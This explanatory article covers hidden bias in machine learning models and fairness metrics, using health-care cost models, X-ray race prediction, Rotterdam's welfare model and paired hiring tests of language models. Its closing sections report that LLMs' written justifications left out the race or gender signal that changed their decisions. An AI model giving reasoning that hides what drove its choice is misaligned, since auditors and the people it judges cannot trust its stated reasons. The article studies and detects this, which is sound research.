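# Hidden Biases in Machine Learning Models and Whose Harms Fairness Metrics Capture

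## What do bias, harm and fairness metric mean?

Machine learning models are programs that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare offices to pick claims for investigation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do the same tasks by reading a person's file and writing a decision. Any of these models can treat people differently for reasons its builders neither intended nor noticed. Auditors usually check for this with a group fairness metric, which is a number, such as an error rate, that they compute for each group and compare.

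Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the young field of fairness research, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) still describes a "bewildering number of definitions". Much of the confusion comes from the word "bias" and from a few percentages with similar names.

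### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

Suppose a language model scores job applications from 0 to 100. A tester gives it each application twice, once with a formal cover letter and once with a casual one that has the same content. The formal versions score four points higher on average. The model is biased in the descriptive sense, meaning that its output shifts systematically with some attribute.

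Measuring the shift does not show that it is wrong. An employer hiring someone to draft contracts may have good reason to reward formal writing. If the job is stacking shelves, the same four points count against people who learned English late or left school early, for a reason unrelated to the work. An *unfair bias* is a bias that violates some moral or legal standard, so an accusation of unfair bias is incomplete until the accuser names the standard.

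*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) lists some possible standards of fairness: equal treatment, demographic proportionality, individual desert, historical repair, need and expected welfare. These standards often conflict. For example, giving a student with a disability extra time in an exam departs from identical treatment, but a standard based on need requires it.

A model can also be accurate and still open to moral objection. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) presents Danks and London's division of bias into statistical bias (data that misrepresent the population), legal bias (prejudice that breaks written rules against discrimination) and moral bias (departure from principles such as equity). A language model may accurately reproduce how people use gendered words, and so be free of statistical bias, but still reinforce old stereotypes about men and women. Mitchell and colleagues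 similarly distinguish between data that do not match the world as it is and a world that does not match how it should be. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that this distinction does not supply the philosophical theory needed to say how the world should be.

Research papers often use "bias" only in the descriptive sense, to mean a shift in a model's output. A researcher can measure the shift by changing one attribute, holding the rest fixed and recording the difference. Whether the shift wrongs anyone depends on the job, the country's law and a view of what people are owed. A team that tests hundreds of attributes can't settle these questions for each one, so it reports only the difference.

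That division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does the other half, but often nobody does. Neuman cites Blodgett and colleagues' 2020 review of language-technology research, which found many studies that identify differences without clearly specifying the harm or why the pattern should change. Readers then supply their own meaning. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on where algorithmic bias comes from, describes exchanges between AI researchers and social scholars as rather acrimonious, with repeated misunderstanding and equivocation.

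The developers of Fairlearn, an open-source package for computing fairness metrics, avoid the word "bias" when they describe what it does. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide defines unfair behaviour by its impact on people, because the causes (prejudice in society, too little data on some group, features of the system itself) are hard to tell apart and often compound one another.

A *hidden bias* is one that the people who built or run the model have not noticed. It may or may not be unfair.

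### Four terms for reading a screening model

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. Auditors sometimes compare groups that the law doesn't list, such as native and non-native speakers of a language, so Fairlearn uses the broader term "sensitive feature".

The *target* is the quantity that a model learns to predict. It may differ from what the model's users care about. For example, a hospital wants to know which patients would benefit from care, but its records contain the cost of each patient's care, so cost becomes the target.

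The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the property in question, such as the share of claims that contain an error or the share of borrowers who default.

Many models produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag everyone who scores above a *threshold* that the operator picks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which a threshold of 0.50 wrongly flags 9.3% of the people in one group who lack the property and misses 52.6% of those who have it. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the same people and scores changes these rates to 26.9% and 26.6%.

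### One table, several metrics

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to pick claims for investigation, and the property it is looking for is an error in the claim. The office screens 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people whose claims contain an error and 20% of those whose claims do not. The numbers are invented, and the base rates are high so that the results are round numbers.

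| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claim contains an error | 500 | 200 |
| … and the model flags it (right flag) | 400 | 160 |
| … and the model misses it | 100 | 40 |
| Claim is correct | 500 | 800 |
| … and the model flags it (wrong flag) | 100 | 160 |
| … and the model leaves it alone | 400 | 640 |

The basic metrics are all divisions of one line of this table by another.

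| Metric | Count | Divided by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | claims with an error | everyone in the group | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | all flags | everyone in the group | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags | people with correct claims | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | missed errors | people whose claims contain an error | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags | all flags | 20% | 50% |
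| False positive share | wrong flags | everyone in the group | 10% | 16% |

Three of these metrics use the same number of wrong flags, 100 in group A and 160 in group B, and differ only in what they divide it by. The false positive rate is the same for both groups, since one in five people with a correct claim is investigated in each. The false discovery rate is much higher for group B, where half of all investigations are of people who made no error, compared with a fifth in group A. The false positive share is also higher for group B, where 16 in 100 people face a needless investigation, compared with 10 in 100 in group A.

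All three readings are correct. The model applies the same 80% and 20% rates to both groups, but group B has more people with correct claims who can be flagged by mistake, and fewer people with errors to catch. The gap comes entirely from this difference in base rates. When base rates differ, no model that produces both right and wrong flags can equalise the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates across groups at once. This follows from an identity that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits to Chouldechova (2017).

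Many papers report the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are right, instead of the false discovery rate. Here it is 80% for one group and 50% for the other. A group's positive predictive value and false discovery rate always add up to 100%, so, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, requiring one to be equal across groups is the same as requiring the other to be equal.

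The selection rate is the easiest metric to compute and the least informative about mistakes. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers automated tools for human resources, lists ignoring the true outcome as the metric's weakness. If the office replaced the model with a lottery that flagged 320 members of group B, the selection rate would still be 32%, but on average only 64 of those flags would be right and 256 would be wrong.

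### Calibration and the impact ratio

*Calibration* is a property of scores, so it cannot be checked from a table of flags. A score is calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 have the property, and likewise for every other score. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains why people want calibration within groups. Without it, two people with the same predicted risk can have different true risks depending on their group, so decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other. An official who notices this also has a reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups, which is itself discrimination.

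Calibration does not make the other metrics equal across groups. In the worked example about thresholds, the score was calibrated, but at a common threshold of 0.50 the two groups' false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%.

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B it is 32 / 50, or 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US guidelines on hiring and promotion, federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

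The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. The guidelines say that differences based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, even when the ratio is below 0.8. If an employer hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have closed the gap. They also say that a ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in statistical and practical terms. For example, with 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9 and a difference of 5,000 people.

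The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission approved a final rule in December 2026 rescinding the guidelines. In an earlier summary of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review, the commission left other agencies free to interpret and apply the guidelines as before.

The ratio is also harder to apply outside hiring because selection isn't always a benefit. Job applicants want to be selected, but in the welfare office selection means an investigation, so the benefit is to be left alone. The model leaves alone 50% of group A and 68% of group B, which gives group A a ratio of 0.74. The same table therefore puts group B below the 0.8 line if a flag is a benefit, and group A below it if a flag is a burden. The formula can't determine which applies, so the analyst has to know what happens to people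 after they are flagged.

### Groups, individuals and harms

*Group fairness* requires that a number, such as the selection rate or the false positive rate, be equal or nearly equal across groups. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar treatment, whatever groups they belong to. Applying either definition involves a major decision about which number to equalize or which similarities count. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* notes that the algorithm's designer often chooses among the group definitions.

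A *harm of allocation* occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. A *harm of representation* occurs when a system stereotypes a group or treats it as though it did not exist. One of Fairlearn's examples is a search for historical sites near St. Louis that omits Cahokia, the remains of a large Native American city. The metrics in the table concern allocation. Fairlearn's developers say their package suits harms of allocation and differences in how well a system works for different people, because these are the easiest to measure.

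### What somebody chose to record

A fairness metric covers only the groups and outcomes that somebody chose to record. This limit is easy to miss in the invented table because every cell is filled in.

A real welfare office learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. It would know that 100 of its 500 flags in group A were wrong, and 160 of its 320 in group B. It would not know how many of the remaining 500 people in group A and 680 in group B had errors in their claims. It could therefore compute the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share. It could estimate the false positive rate, the one metric on which wrong flags look equal, only if it also investigated a random sample of the people the model did not flag.

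The group labels also depend on a choice. The 1978 guidelines told US employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups. They did not cover duties under age and disability discrimination laws, so an employer could follow them fully and have no figures on applicants over 50. On 8 December 2026 the commission also voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused the data to favour some groups over others. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove".

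If the welfare office never records who belongs to group A and who to group B, it can only compute metrics for all 2,000 people together. It flagged 820 of them, 260 wrongly, which gives a false discovery rate of 32%. Half of the flags in group B are still wrong, but the office can't detect this with any metric it can compute.

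## How does a model become biased without its designers noticing?

Developers usually test a model on records held back from training, counting how often its prediction for each person matches that person's record. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data. It doesn't catch a model that has learned a fault running through all the records, because the held-back records contain the same fault. Most of the biases below go unnoticed for this reason, and a few because a single accuracy figure averages over very different cases.

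### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Some programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, the hospitals and insurers that run these programmes use commercial models to rank patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and bills.

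The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. The model did not receive race as an input, but at that percentile Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

The bias came from the choice of what to predict. The makers wanted to find patients with great health needs, but they trained the model to predict the next year's medical costs, which insurance claims record precisely. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Whatever the reasons, an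 accurate prediction of cost underestimates the needs of patients whose care costs less than that of equally sick patients.

The score was roughly calibrated within each group as a predictor of cost, so a test against costs found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in costs the following year and White patients had $4,995, and the two groups' costs stayed close across the scale.

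The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on how ill patients actually were, which no model knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target:

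| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A realistic change of target thus nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to question the choice of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found the same pattern with a different statistic. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

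Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. This bias is visible only across thousands of patients, so a doctor who sees them one at a time is unlikely to notice it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes the same point about a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

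The manufacturer of the cost model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then tried training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped for a better version in a future release.

Since then, the law has changed more than the industry's habit of measuring need in dollars. A US rule in the Federal Register (2024) covers discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to the American College of Radiology, organisations under the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The College also warned that changing policy priorities had made enforcement less certain. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade magazine, reported that a new AI risk tool had outperformed a standard Medicare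 model, partly on the evidence that the new tool's high-risk group cost more, at $31,078 a year against $22,219. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025) criticises programmes that target patients who are already expensive, since spending on them tends to fall anyway. It recommends targeting patients whose spending is about to rise, which may be a better forecast but is still a forecast of spending.

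### Labels that record somebody's opinion

Many models learn from labels that record someone's judgement, such as a supervisor's rating or a doctor's diagnosis, rather than a fact, such as the amount of a medical bill. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues whose models both perform worse for women. One colleague's model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. The other's model learned to score job applicants from human ratings. He also adds more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

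Suppose raters give women half a point less than equally good men. A model that also deducts half a point from women will match the held-back ratings better than one that doesn't, so the biased model scores higher on the accuracy test.

*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or a clinic's lack of resources instead of real differences in disease. If a doctor dismisses a woman's chest pain, her record shows no heart disease, and a model that predicts she has it is marked wrong when tested against that record.

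Raters can also bias a model without being prejudiced, simply by being inconsistent. If one welfare caseworker records a late form as a violation and a colleague in another district lets it pass, the model learns to predict more violations in the first district. Arrests are an often disputed label for the same reason. Courts use them to measure crime, but police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the same conduct leads to more arrests in the closely watched ones.

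### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A designer who worries about discrimination may delete race or sex from the data, but a model can usually still infer it from the other columns. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and each of three independent features correctly indicates a person's group 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78% of the time. With 11 such features, it is right 92% of the time. Even with features that are each right only 55% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 84% of the time. Real features overlap, so each adds less than in this calculation, but real datasets can have hundreds of them.

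A model can become biased without anyone programming it to. If group membership helps predict the target in the training records, training gives weight to the features that carry information about membership, and those features act as proxies for it. The proxies also improve accuracy on the held-back records, so the model scores better on the test for using them.

Stand-in variables can also reflect attributes that no law protects. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, though none of them is relevant to strokes. They identify people who see doctors often, so a model that uses them may work less well for people who rarely do.

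### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to identify a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists have generally believed nobody can do. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers looked for an obvious stand-in for race and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The models could usually identify race from one ninth of the image, so there was no single region to remove.

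An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), describes a test more directly relevant to diagnosis. The team froze a model trained only to detect disease, then trained one new layer to predict race from the model's internal features, with an AUC of 0.86. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

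It is still unclear which features the image models use to predict race. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from X-rays largely to non-biological factors, such as how staff take the images. For heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and that cropping the images tightly reduced accuracy almost to chance. However, Gichoya and colleagues' X-ray models still worked at other hospitals and on images from a single type of equipment, which is evidence against explaining the predictions by a peculiarity of one hospital or its equipment.

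Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found reason to suspect that models that diagnose disease make use of race. They studied CheXzero, a chest X-ray model about as accurate as radiologists. Its rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. Its internal features also predicted, with an AUC of 0.78, whether a patient was Black, while radiologists did barely better than guessing. The researchers thought that the model's ability to predict race might explain its larger differences in missed disease.

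One study weakens that explanation. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of six models' features that predicted race and then retrained the disease predictors. The AUC for disease fell by only 0.0015 on average, while removing heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. The method removes only linear patterns, and a more flexible model could still recover race from what remained, but a nonlinear method also ranked race far below heart failure. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the performance gaps between racial groups.

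In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC. But when they applied the same threshold to every group, false positive rates differed between groups. At one hospital the difference was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. A developer who compared only AUC between groups would have missed these differences.

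Kim and colleagues do report racial gaps in AUC, averaging 0.069, on images from one of the same hospitals. Chance may explain part of these gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that when a model is tested on several groups, its best and worst scores will differ somewhat in any finite sample, even if it serves every group equally well.

Models can learn to use race as a shortcut. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) produced such shortcuts in models for Alzheimer's disease by deliberately unbalancing the training data by race and sex. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found that ordinary chest X-ray models used race this way "only to a minor degree, if at all". Deleting the race column from a dataset doesn't remove racial information from the images. The 2026 results suggest that removing it from a model's features may not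 equalize errors across racial groups either, and that hospitals should check their thresholds before retraining models.

### Rare cases inside a common label

One label can cover several kinds of case. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test set have the label "lung cancer", of whom 900 have a common form and 100 a rare one. The model finds 855 of the common cases (95%) and 30 of the rare ones (30%), but the developer sees only a single detection rate of 88.5%. An update that finds 20 more common cases but misses 15 rare ones the model used to find raises the overall rate to 89%, so it looks like an improvement.

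Researchers call this *hidden stratification*. A fairness metric may not reveal it either. If men and women get the rare form equally often, the model can have the same false negative rate for both while missing most patients with that form. To find the problem, somebody has to record which form each patient has.

*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* cites skin-disease models that did worse on uncommon diseases and on darker skin. Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which shrinking a model, or training it with strong privacy protection, reduced performance most on under-represented examples.

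The same signal can also mean different things within one dataset. Suresh and Guttag describe a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases that would suggest aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. The researchers learned this by hiring people from the community to interpret the posts.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it wrongly turns down a whole class of applicants, it never collects the records that would reveal the mistake, and testing its model on past borrowers leaves those applicants out. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects welfare offices that learn the truth only about the claims they investigate.

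Bias can also sustain itself. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 welfare claims, and 10% of the claims in each contain an error. The office happens to investigate 200 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 20 errors and 10. If it treats every other claim as correct, the first district's error rate seems twice as high, at 2% against 1%. The office then divides the next year's 300 investigations in that proportion and again finds 20 errors and 10. Each year's results seem to confirm that the first district is worse, although the true error rates are the same. If the office instead investigated only the district that looked worse, it would get no new evidence about the other.

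### Rotterdam's welfare model

A welfare fraud model in Rotterdam had several of these faults. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and on average it investigated the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The "fraud" label included unintentional violations. The 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and around 20 variables about language.

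The model learned only from people whom the city had already investigated. The city had selected some of them at random, but others through anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample.

This mixture can create a bias by itself. Suppose 40% of investigations based on tips and 20% of theme investigations find a violation. If 80% of the investigated women but only 20% of the investigated men were chosen because of tips, then 36% of those women and 24% of those men will have a violation on file, even if women and men in the city break the rules equally often. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups, if any, this affected in Rotterdam.

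The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Even so, age was by far the most influential input, and younger people got higher scores.

The journalists isolated the effect of one attribute by scoring everyone in the data twice and changing only that attribute. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people when they were scored as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when they were scored as women rather than men. Changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02 in the score, but the actual women in the data scored only about 0.01 higher than the men on average because other inputs partly masked the effect. A plain comparison of averages would therefore have understated it. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother as when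 they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

Some of this was unfair bias by one legal standard. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high-risk by language. The journalists could not compare error rates between groups because the city withheld the investigations' results.

Rotterdam could have found its model's bias earlier. The code included a script to check whether any gender, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. According to the city, it changed the variables four times and suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. The result of the ordinary accuracy test was also a reason for concern, since the model was only 50% better than random selection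 at finding fraud. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called its performance "essentially random guessing".

### Do models only mirror society?

The common defence that biased models only reflect the society that produced their data is partly true. Hospitals were already spending less on Black patients before anyone trained a model on their billing data. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*, a term that also covers the gender stereotypes that language models learn from ordinary text.

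Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients at the same hospital, and the models' high-risk groups were 14%, 21% and 27% Black. The patient data can't explain that difference, because the researchers changed only the target, the outcome each model was trained to predict.

Historical bias is one of seven sources of harm on Suresh and Guttag's list. Rephrasing each source as a question turns the list into a checklist, and every item involves a decision for the designers or operators to make.

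| Source of harm | Question to ask | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Would accurate data still lead to harm? | Whether to build the model, or to rebalance the data |
| Representation bias | Are some of the people it will score scarce in the data? | Whom to sample |
| Measurement bias | Do the target and the inputs mean the same thing for every group? | The target, the inputs and who does the labelling |
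| Aggregation bias | Does one signal mean different things for different people? | Whether one model should serve everyone |
| Learning bias | Does training sacrifice some cases to others? | The training objective, the model's size and its privacy settings |
| Evaluation bias | Does the test data resemble the people it will score? | The test data and the metrics |
| Deployment bias | Do people use the output as its designers intended? | Who acts on the score, and for what purpose |

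Selective labels don't have their own row. They affect who is in the data, what the labels mean and who the test covers, so a team could work through the list and still overlook them. The usual remedy is a random sample. Rotterdam had one, but it mixed the results into the training data with those from tips and theme investigations. If Rotterdam had kept the random cases separate, it could have used them to estimate the model's error rates among ordinary recipients, including young people and those with poor Dutch.

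## How are unstated biases found in language models?

Unlike Rotterdam's welfare model, language models can write out their reasoning before giving a decision. In several studies, however, the reasoning left out an attribute that had changed the decision, so an auditor cannot rely on reading it to find biases. Researchers detect such an *unstated bias* by changing the attribute and checking whether the decision changes.

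### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher makes two versions of a file that differ in one attribute, gives both to the model and counts how often the decision changes. The journalists in Rotterdam did this when they rescored every welfare recipient with a different gender or level of Dutch. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had already used the method on human employers in a US experiment published in 2004. They sent out fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

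Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the employers with 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, made these decisions:

| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both applicants | 22,628 |
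| Yes only to the applicant with a White name | 953 |
| Yes only to the applicant with a Black name | 443 |

Only the flipped pairs, in which the model called back one name but not the other, affect the gap in callback rates. The White name got the callback in 510 more of these pairs than the Black name did. Out of 24,024 total pairs, that makes the model's callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White names.

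Some flips have nothing to do with race, because any small edit to the text can change a borderline decision. Those flips should go in each direction about equally often. *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. It takes the difference between the two counts of flips, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the total number of flips. Here the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. If race made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in 20.

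A paired test doesn't require records of anyone's race or sex, because the researcher writes the attribute into the file. It can also cover attributes that employers don't record, such as an informal writing style. But it measures how the model responds to the researcher's files, which may differ from real applications.

### Dialect and word associations

A model can respond to race even when nobody mentions it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this with African American English in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with versions in standard American English and put them into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be". Then they measured how likely each model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also used a second set of tweets in the two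 dialects whose content did not match, and their published figures combine both sets.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. Among defendants guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others to death. These percentages don't predict real trial outcomes, because courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, but almost every model treated dialect speakers more harshly.

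Part of the explanation may be that developers train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average favourability of the models' adjectives for African Americans rose from -0.2 to 1.0, but for dialect speakers it barely changed, from -1.1 to -1.0. The researchers suggest that people know to look for open racism and remove it, but don't notice prejudice against a way of speaking.

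*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between direct and indirect tests. GPT-4 did well on three standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to answer, it said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. The researchers then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each word. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared. Some of the racial bias may reflect associations with the colour words more than with people, since "black" has gloomy meanings in English and the bias was smaller when the researchers used African names.

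Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having a model write profiles of two people and then assign them to two jobs, such as executive and secretary. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Since one of the two has to get the better job, even a slight preference can produce a visible choice. The test shows the direction of a bias well, but it is little help in estimating how many applicants would lose an interview if the model judged them one at a time.

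### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate could remove gaps by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for simple tests. With such an instruction, four open models (which anyone can download and inspect) had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

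The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction, and reached 15 with some single wordings. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

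It was hard to predict which details of the prompt would matter. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read a description of Meta and answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which they suspected was responsible, left the gaps about the same size.

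Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications, even where the gaps were significant. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic signal, and its reasoning never mentioned the signal.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. This alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race, because the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways.

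### Editing a model's internal representations

Better evidence came from changing the models themselves. As a language model reads a text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer of its network. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these lists that carries race, and neutralised it in four steps:

1. They gave the model short invented scenarios about White and Black people and averaged its internal numbers for each group.
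2. They subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction along which the model's representations of the two groups differ.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every list of numbers to the midpoint along that direction and left the rest alone.

In symbols, a list *v* becomes *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*, where *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v·u* is the position of *v* along it, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose the White average is at 3 and the Black average is at 1, so the midpoint is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end up at 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. The researchers did the same for gender.

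The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, even though the invented scenarios did not involve colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it. In the chest X-ray models that Kim and colleagues studied, by contrast, removing racial information hardly changed the predictions of disease.

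An employer can make this edit only with access to the model's internals, which it doesn't have for most commercial models. Somebody also has to choose the attribute in advance, so the edit would do nothing about a bias nobody had thought of. Karvonen and Marks covered two racial groups and two genders.

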